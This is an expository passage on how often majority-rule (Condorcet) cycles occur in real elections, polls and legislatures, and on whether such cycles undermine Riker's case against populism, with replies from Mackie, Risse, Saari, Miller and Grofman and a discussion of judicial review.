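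The broadest study so far is Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), which covers 253 national elections in 59 countries. Its 424,413 survey respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of alternatives. They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. Cycles among alternatives ranked below a Condorcet winner were nearly as rare. Of the roughly 8,100 sets of three alternatives in the data, only five were cyclic.

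Narrow majorities don't necessarily bring an election close to a cycle. Among the Dutch respondents in 2017, the party D66 beat the VVD by 342–327, the VVD beat GroenLinks by 376–368, and D66 narrowly beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results would create a cycle, but GroenLinks would have to overtake the VVD while the VVD overtook D66. Only people who ranked GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66 contribute to both changes, and they made up about 5% of the sample. Random variation is therefore unlikely to reverse both results at once.

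Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. Voters gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left-right scale, and they seldom ranked the party in the middle last. But a single dimension didn't fully describe most electorates, since statistical tests found two underlying dimensions in 34% of the elections and three in 49%. The lack of cycles is still consistent with McKelvey's theorem, because the theorem allows proposals anywhere in a policy space and these voters were comparing only a handful of parties.

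A few large electorates have probably had cycles. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. Based on work by Richard Potthoff and Michael Munger, Barbaro and Kurella also think a cycle was likely in the 2016 US presidential election.

### Ranked ballots

Ranked ballots are better evidence than ratings, because voters write the rankings themselves and the results count. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, analyzed nearly 2,000 such elections:

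| Elections | Number | Average number of candidates | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 0 |

Under the impartial culture model, a large election lacks a Condorcet winner 25% of the time with five candidates and 37% of the time with seven. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) found Condorcet winners in 419 of 421 elections.

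The first of the two American exceptions was a city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021. McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, identified it as the first known political election in the United States without a Condorcet winner. The second was a school board election in Oakland, California, in 2022. If we split the margins that Todd and Volić report into Saari's two parts, rounded to whole votes, we get:

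| Election | Result | Margin | Basic part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Worlobah over Arab | 15 | −89 | 104 |
| | Arab over Gordon | 225 | 121 | 104 |
| | Gordon over Worlobah | 73 | −31 | 104 |
| Oakland | Hutchinson over Resnick | 299 | −2 | 301 |
| | Resnick over Manigo | 557 | 256 | 301 |
| | Manigo over Hutchinson | 46 | −255 | 301 |

In both elections the cyclic part was only about 1% of the votes. It produced a cycle because the basic part was also very small, meaning the three leading candidates were almost tied. These cycles were quite different from the one in Fred's election, where each candidate beat the next by at least two to one. None of the leading candidates was Pareto-dominated, since each was some voters' first choice.

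Groups with few voters have cycles more often. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, many of them small, and only 74% had a Condorcet winner. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. The polls without a Condorcet winner did not all have cycles, because a tie can also prevent one, especially in a small group.

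### Austrian exit polls in Saari's coordinates

Saari's geometry can show how close an election came to a cycle. *An Analysis of the Styrian Parliamentary Elections in 2015 and 2019* (Klamler 2024) applies it to exit polls from the Austrian state of Styria, with about 1,000 respondents at each election. In 2019 the six parties could be ranked in 720 ways, but only 227 of these rankings appeared in the poll. If the respondents had chosen rankings at random, we would expect about 500.

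For the Social Democrats (SPÖ), the People's Party (ÖVP) and the liberal NEOS, the poll gives this profile:

| Ranking | Respondents |
|---|---|
| SPÖ, ÖVP, NEOS | 91 |
| SPÖ, NEOS, ÖVP | 234 |
| NEOS, SPÖ, ÖVP | 184 |
| NEOS, ÖVP, SPÖ | 125 |
| ÖVP, NEOS, SPÖ | 150 |
| ÖVP, SPÖ, NEOS | 88 |

All six rankings are common, so the profile doesn't satisfy value restriction. But its cyclic coefficient is only about −3.7. With the same basic component, the coefficient would have to be below about −77 to produce a cycle in that direction, or above about 103 to produce one in the opposite direction. NEOS beat the SPÖ, and both beat the ÖVP.

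The result was much closer when Klamler replaced the ÖVP with the Communist Party (KPÖ). The SPÖ beat the KPÖ with 51.6%, NEOS beat the SPÖ with 52.6%, and NEOS beat the KPÖ with 50.4%. If about four respondents (0.4%) had switched their order of NEOS and the KPÖ, the three parties would have been on the edge of a cycle. The cyclic part of each margin was about 2.5% of the respondents, compared with 0.8% when the ÖVP was included. The basic part changed more, with its largest margin falling from 24% to 3%.

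The margin is so narrow that a poll of this size can't show whether the whole electorate had a majority cycle. We can rule out a cycle with more confidence for other sets of parties. For the SPÖ, the ÖVP and the right-wing Freedom Party, 36% of the respondents would have had to switch their order of two parties to produce a cycle.

### Legislatures

Legislatures rarely record their members' full rankings. An amended bill, the original bill and no bill form three pairs, but members normally vote on only two of them. A historian who suspects a cycle therefore has to infer the result of the third.

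The bills for federal aid to schools in the 1950s illustrate the difficulty. In the simplified account given earlier, there is a cycle only if the original bill would have passed on its own. If it would have failed, as the amended bill did, then the status quo was the Condorcet winner and there was no cycle.

William Riker collected many such cases. One was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, an amendment that would have banned slavery in any territory the United States acquired from Mexico. The House of Representatives could fund peace negotiations with the ban, fund them without it, or provide no money. Riker divided the members into blocs, estimated how each bloc ranked these options, and concluded that the majorities formed a cycle.

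Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's main cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He argued that Riker had misjudged the preferences of important groups, and that more plausible rankings gave no cycle. In his view, nearly every published example of a political cycle is mistaken. Mackie's rankings are also reconstructions, so they can't prove that there was no cycle. But Riker needed stronger evidence than his own estimated rankings to show that cycles had shaped American history.

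Harrison-Trainor mentions other claimed cycles, in amendments to a 1953 US agricultural spending bill and in decisions of the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. But Regenwetter and colleagues report that researchers have found almost no cycles in legislators' voting records, even counting those that strategic voting may have created. Such records are weak evidence either way, because they cover only the proposals that reached a vote.

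### Does deliberation help?

Some supporters of deliberative democracy think discussion can prevent cycles without making people agree on the best option. People may only need to agree on what the issue is about, for example whether a choice of energy policies is mainly about cost or about pollution. They could then place the options in the same order along a line, even if they prefer different ones.

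List, Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. For each poll, they looked for the ordering of the options under which the largest share of participants had single-peaked preferences, and compared that share before and after the discussions. The share generally rose, and it rose more for issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned more. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

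This is good evidence that deliberation can give preferences more structure, but less direct evidence that it prevents cycles. As the example with 101 voters showed, a cycle can survive even when only one voter's preferences are not single-peaked. Discussion might also draw attention to a second dimension that people had ignored. If cycles among a few options are already rare, deliberation can prevent only a few.

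### What the counts can miss

An election can reveal a cycle only among the alternatives on the ballot. Parties choose candidates and committees choose proposals, often after dropping options that would have divided their supporters. A candidate who beats everyone on the ballot might lose to someone who did not run. Barbaro and Kurella had to leave out several US presidential elections because the surveys asked for ratings of only two candidates.

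Incomplete ballots can create or conceal cycles. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, two rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. A beats B 5–2, B beats C 5–2, and C beats A 4–3. If the two BCA voters list only B, their ballots no longer count for C against A, so A beats C 3–2 and appears to be the Condorcet winner. In Minneapolis, voters could rank only three of the five candidates, and *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) suggests that the cycle might have disappeared if they could have ranked all five. Oakland voters could rank all the candidates.

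These counts leave out hidden cycles. Comparing Condorcet winners with Borda winners gives some idea of how often hidden cycles matter, because the two differ only because of the cyclic component. Barbaro and Kurella report that 93.4% of the Borda winners in their elections were also Condorcet winners. In the other 6.6%, or about 17 elections, removing the cyclic component would have changed the winner, although nearly all of them had no visible cycle at the top.

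## Do cycles make the will of the people meaningless?

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that voting cannot reveal a will of the people. By populism he meant a theory of what voting is for. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, populists in this sense think that the will of the people ought to be government policy, and that people are free when their wishes are law. Riker's case against them has four premises:

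1. Reasonable voting rules can choose different winners from the same rankings.
2. Majority cycles are possible, and a group may have one without knowing it.
3. Agenda setters and strategic voters can exploit this to change the result.
4. Nobody can reliably tell which results they have changed.

Riker concluded that we can't read any election result as the people's will. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes his claim that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". Riker thought elections still had one important use, letting citizens remove officials they disapproved of. He called this more modest view liberalism. According to Mackie, his position was close to orthodoxy in political science.

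### Different rules, different winners

Saari gives an example in which 15 people choose a drink:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | Milk, wine, beer |
| 5 | Beer, wine, milk |
| 4 | Wine, beer, milk |

Milk wins a plurality vote with six first places. In a runoff between the top two, beer beats milk 9–6. In pairwise votes, wine beats milk 9–6 and beer 10–5. Each drink wins under a familiar rule, so Riker's first premise is true.

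The example gives less support to his conclusion. Nine of the 15 people rank milk last, and wine wins both the Borda count and the pairwise votes. Wine loses under plurality voting because only first choices count, and the runoff eliminates wine before second choices are counted.

In many other cases, the reasonable rules pick the same winner. Among the national elections in the previous section, more than 90% of the Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. Disagreement in the remaining cases doesn't make these results meaningless. Riker could answer that most elections record only first choices, so we can't tell from the ballots whether the rules would pick the same winner. That is a good reason to collect rankings, but it doesn't show that the voters' preferences have no clear winner.

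### Cycles that nobody sees

Mackie replies, mainly on empirical grounds, that cycles and manipulation are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to undermine democracy. The evidence presented earlier supports him on frequency.

A defender of Riker can say that it doesn't matter how often cycles occur. If the majority's will is what makes a decision legitimate, this principle should work whatever preferences people have, and it gives no answer in a cycle. But a principle can guide most decisions and leave a few to some other method. A vote between two candidates can end in a tie, and nobody concludes that all two-candidate elections are meaningless.

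A better argument for Riker concerns the options that nobody has proposed. Levmore, in *Public Choice Defended*, imagines three groups choosing whether Greece, Egypt or Turkey should receive $1 billion in aid. Egypt is the Condorcet winner, but an opponent could try to split its supporters by proposing aid to Egypt on condition that it spends the money in the United States. This can create a cycle if the groups rank the new option as follows:

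| Group | Original ranking | Ranking with the new option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greece, Egypt, Turkey | Greece, conditional aid, Egypt, Turkey |
| 2 | Egypt, Turkey, Greece | Egypt, Turkey, Greece, conditional aid |
| 3 | Turkey, Egypt, Greece | Turkey, conditional aid, Egypt, Greece |

If the groups are of equal size, conditional aid now beats Egypt, Egypt beats Turkey, and Turkey beats conditional aid. Levmore thinks that with enough new proposals, someone can divide almost any winning coalition.

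Mackie considers many such cycles harmless because their options are so similar. For example, it may matter little whether a country receives $1 billion or $1.2 billion. Levmore objects that $200 million matters a great deal to people whose project loses its funding. In the example above, the cycle also includes Turkey, so more is at stake than the difference between two versions of aid to Egypt.

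The example shows that we can't infer from a vote that aid to Egypt is what the majority wants most out of everything it could have. But a majority did prefer Egypt to each of the other two countries, and that remains true after someone thinks of a fourth option.

A group that expects a cycle can also agree in advance on how to resolve it. In *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, Grofman (1993) describes a university department that must vote yes or no on a controversial question or leave it to the dean. One group ranks the options yes, dean, no. A second, which wants to avoid blame, ranks them dean, no, yes. The third objects to giving the dean more power and ranks them no, yes, dean. If no group has a majority, yes beats the dean, the dean beats no, and no beats yes. Grofman suggests resolving the cycle by keeping the status quo, eliminating the option with the fewest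 first places, or using the Borda count. People may disagree about which method is best, but he thinks they would rarely reject the result of one they had adopted beforehand.

### Does possible manipulation spoil every result?

Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* criticizes Riker's claim that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". The conclusion doesn't follow, because how much we should doubt an election result depends on how common manipulation is and how far it can change the outcome. If a few banknotes are forgeries that shopkeepers can't spot, every note is slightly less trustworthy, but most are still genuine.

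Grofman thinks Riker's followers exaggerate both. He also questions whether strategic voting is dishonest. When voters in Fred's election looked ahead, group 1 voted for Barb instead of Ann, because Ann would have lost to Fred. Grofman would call a vote for Ann "optimistic" rather than sincere, since it makes sense only for someone who expects her to win.

Agenda control is a more serious problem, because one person can use it against everyone else. But it can require a lot of information. Grofman re-examined the flying club that Plott and Levine had steered towards the fleet they preferred, and found that the club apparently had a Condorcet winner. Almost any other agenda would have defeated the plan. The plan also depended on knowing the members' preferences while keeping them from realizing that a Condorcet winner existed. When another researcher asked colleagues at Caltech about their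 preferences for a study of faculty decisions, some refused to answer and others lied.

### Voting as evidence

The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn replied to Riker in 1986. Like Condorcet, they treated votes as evidence about a right answer, such as which policy would best serve the public. Evidence can be useful even if it is sometimes misleading or inconsistent.

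Condorcet's jury theorem shows how this could work. Suppose voters choose between two options, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. With three voters, the majority is right about 65% of the time, and with 101 voters, about 98%. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%.

The theorem covers only two options, but H. P. Young extended the idea to more. Risse explains that Kemeny's rule then finds the ranking most likely to be correct, while the Borda count finds the alternative most likely to be the best, provided that voters are only slightly better than chance. Condorcet's 81 voters show how these can differ. This is how many of their 243 pairwise votes agree with each ranking:

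| Ranking | ABC | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes that agree | 170 | 169 | 130 | 113 | 74 | 73 |

Suppose all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, and each pairwise vote is an independent judgment with a chance p of being right. A ranking that agrees with one more vote than another is then p/(1 − p) times as likely to be correct. If p is 60%, only the top two rankings matter, and the probability of being the best alternative is 60% for A and 40% for B. If p is 51%, the other rankings matter too. BCA has more support than ACB, so B becomes more likely than A to be the best, by about 50% to 48%.

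The votes are still meaningful here, even though the two rules disagree. The evidence for A and B is almost evenly balanced, but C is very unlikely to be best.

This defense has two limits. First, it depends on how voters judge. If they are wrong more often than right, a larger electorate makes the majority less reliable, and if they copy one another, their votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes. Second, the defense needs a right answer. Grofman contrasts weather forecasts, which we can check, with tastes, which we can't. There may be a right answer about which policy would reduce unemployment most, but there is probably none about whether 15 people should drink milk or wine. Coleman and Ferejohn's reply therefore covers only some of the decisions Riker had in mind.

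### Is there a hidden group preference?

Saari's answer applies to tastes as well. He thinks there is a group preference in the voters' rankings, and that badly chosen rules hide it. He looks for it by removing voters whose preferences cancel out, which leads to the Borda count.

In one of his examples, 800 voters decide how a school should respond to an increase in students. There are three positions:

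- **Freeze** (150 voters): larger classes, with no raises and no new teachers.
- **Raises** (300 voters): larger classes, with higher pay for the teachers.
- **Hires** (350 voters): more teachers and the same class sizes, but no raises.

If the school holds separate votes, raises lose 500–300 and hires lose 450–350. The result is a freeze, although 650 of the 800 voters wanted to help the teachers. Saari thinks the voting method distorts what people want in this case.

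Risse replies that these votes describe only part of each position, so they can't show that a majority method fails when voters compare complete options. He completes the example by giving the voters full rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 110 | Freeze, raises, hires |
| 40 | Freeze, hires, raises |
| 140 | Hires, raises, freeze |
| 210 | Hires, freeze, raises |
| 100 | Raises, freeze, hires |
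| 200 | Raises, hires, freeze |

Raises now beat hires 410–390 and the freeze 440–360, so Kemeny's rule ranks raises first. Risse says this result has a good claim to represent the will of the people. But the Borda count ranks hires first, with 940 points to 850 for raises and 610 for the freeze. In Saari's terms, hires have a basic lead of 60 votes over raises, which the cyclic component turns into a 20-vote defeat. Neither rule selects the freeze, but the choice between raises and hires depends on which rule is used.

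Such cases fit what Risse calls the multiplicity thesis, which he first defended in a 2001 article. He argues that several methods can be equally reasonable in the same situation, because each serves a different purpose and the rankings alone don't determine which purpose to choose.

Risse distinguishes between having no recommendation, as when plain majority voting ends in a cycle, and having more than one. Only the first leaves a group without guidance. He accepts that some people who lose would have won under another reasonable rule, but argues that this doesn't undermine the usual justifications of democracy.

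He finds support in work by Steven Brams and Remzi Sanver on approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like. They show that approval voting with sincere voters could produce almost any voting rule's result. In the drinks example, milk wins if everyone approves only a first choice, and wine wins if everyone approves two drinks. If only the four people who rank wine first approve a second drink, beer wins. Brams and Sanver conclude that we should regard such results as acceptable. Riker could use the same example to argue that the choice is arbitrary.

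Risse's thesis is more convincing than Saari's claim that there is a single correct group preference, because Saari's claim depends on the disputed premise that ranking wheels cancel. But Saari is right that a poor rule can hide a great deal about what voters prefer. The voters' rankings may not settle whether the school should raise pay or hire teachers, but they support both options much more strongly than the freeze. They also justify rejecting Fred under any reasonable rule.

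### Can meaningless elections remove officials?

Mackie raises a similar difficulty for Riker's own conclusion, objecting that if election results are meaningless, elections remove officials at random. The Cato Institute compares Riker's view to that of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who valued democracy as a way to change governments peacefully. Even random removal could do that if everyone accepted the result, but it would give officials no reason to govern well.

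Elections can discourage bad government only if voters are more likely to remove officials they disapprove of, so the results must reveal something about what voters want. When an incumbent faces one challenger, no cycle is possible, and the result shows which candidate more voters support. It doesn't show why they support that candidate or whether they would have preferred someone else. Riker is right to warn winners against claiming approval for everything in their program, but his warning doesn't imply that the result means nothing.

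### Do cycles protect minorities?

Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, argues that cycles may help keep democracies stable. Pluralists favor societies whose divisions cut across one another, so that people who disagree about one issue may be allies on another. Miller points out that these are essentially the patterns of preference that lead to majority cycles. Losers can hope to join a different majority later, which gives them a reason to stay in the system.

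Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* illustrates this with a tax. If one faction has a majority, it can make the minority pay most of the tax, and the minority can do nothing about it. Now suppose there are three equal factions, and each wants to pay as little as possible:

| Proposal | Faction 1 pays | Faction 2 pays | Faction 3 pays | Who prefers it to the previous proposal |
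|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| First deal | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | Factions 1 and 2 |
| Second deal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Factions 1 and 3 |
| Equal shares again | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Factions 2 and 3 |

Whoever pays too much can offer one of the others a better deal. James Madison made a related argument in *Federalist* 10, an essay supporting the US Constitution. He thought a large republic would contain more factions than a small one, making it harder for a single majority to oppress everyone else.

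Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, proves part of the connection. He defines a permanent winner as a voter who agrees with the majority on every pair of alternatives, and a permanent loser as one who always disagrees. If either exists, the majority's results match the winner's ranking or the reverse of the loser's, and so are transitive. When there is a majority cycle, therefore, nobody is a permanent winner or loser.

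But a group can have this advantage without a cycle. In an example from the same paper, three voters rank the alternatives ABCD, CBAD and DBCA. The majority ranking is BCAD, and B is everyone's second choice. Each voter loses the vote between B and their favorite, but wins the votes between B and each of the other two alternatives. So nobody always wins or always loses, and the group still has a stable choice, B.

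A cycle ensures that everyone is on the winning side for some pair of alternatives, but the group may never vote on that pair. An agenda setter could keep the same faction out of every deal. Cycles also give no protection to minorities with no potential allies, who need it most. Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* gives the example of Alabama's legislature in the 1930s, where support for racially oppressive laws was so consistent that no change in the agenda would have defeated them.

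Instability also does harm. In *Federalist* 62, Madison asked what merchant would invest in a new business if the law might change before his plans could succeed. The tax cycle wastes nothing directly, because the total stays the same and any change that hurts one faction helps another. But when deals affect the total, as with the council's three projects, a series of majority votes can leave everyone worse off.

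Grofman gives reasons to expect less upheaval than the theory allows. People may come to support a policy because it won a fair vote, and once they have adjusted to it, they may mind losing it more than they would value a similar gain. These effects make cycles less harmful, but they also make it harder for losers to overturn a decision. Miller's argument is therefore strongest when coalitions change from one issue to the next while most individual decisions last.

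### Do cycles justify stronger courts?

Riker wanted firm limits on what majorities could do. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he called the constitutional limits inherited from the eighteenth century the main defense against "populist excesses". He and Barry Weingast also argued that courts should review legislation more strictly, because in a cycle the result may reflect the wishes of whoever controls the agenda rather than the majority's.

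Law & Liberty objects that whether a law is stable has little to do with whether it is constitutional. Alabama's racial laws were stable and unconstitutional, while a tax that another coalition could overturn may be lawful. It adds that in a cycle each possible result has a majority behind it, so the agenda setter isn't imposing a minority's will. Levmore likewise says that the outcome always comes from the options that can win majority support. This is true of the final vote, but the result can still be a poor one. Fred beat Ann by two to one although every voter preferred Connie to him.

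Another argument for strong courts depends on the absence of cycles. In a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the US Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might call for stricter review. On Law & Liberty's reading, this protects groups that can't join new coalitions to overturn laws against them. By this argument, judges should intervene when a hostile majority is too stable, whereas Riker and Weingast worried about majorities that were not stable enough.

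Grofman's main objection to Riker and Weingast's argument is that courts also decide by majority. If three judges disagree about two aspects of a legal text, we can represent their preferred interpretations as points in a plane, like the three voters' preferred budgets for roads and schools, and the same cycles are possible.

Judges can avoid cycles by deciding only whether each law is constitutional, since a vote between two answers can't produce one. But their decisions may then follow no coherent principle. Suppose three judges consider legal limits on political donations. The first would uphold any limit from $1,000 to $3,000, the second any limit from $2,000 to $7,000, and the third any limit from $6,000 to $9,000. The court would uphold limits of $2,500 and $6,500 but strike down a limit of $4,500, even though each judge has a simple and consistent rule.

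Supporters of judicial review can answer that courts can be useful even if they are subject to cycles too. Requiring a law to pass a second body makes it harder for one agenda setter to control the outcome, and judges may protect rights that legislators neglect. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on what courts do well, not on cycles. When a court strikes down a law, the previous law usually returns. If both laws belong to the same majority cycle, the old one expresses the majority's will no better than the new one.
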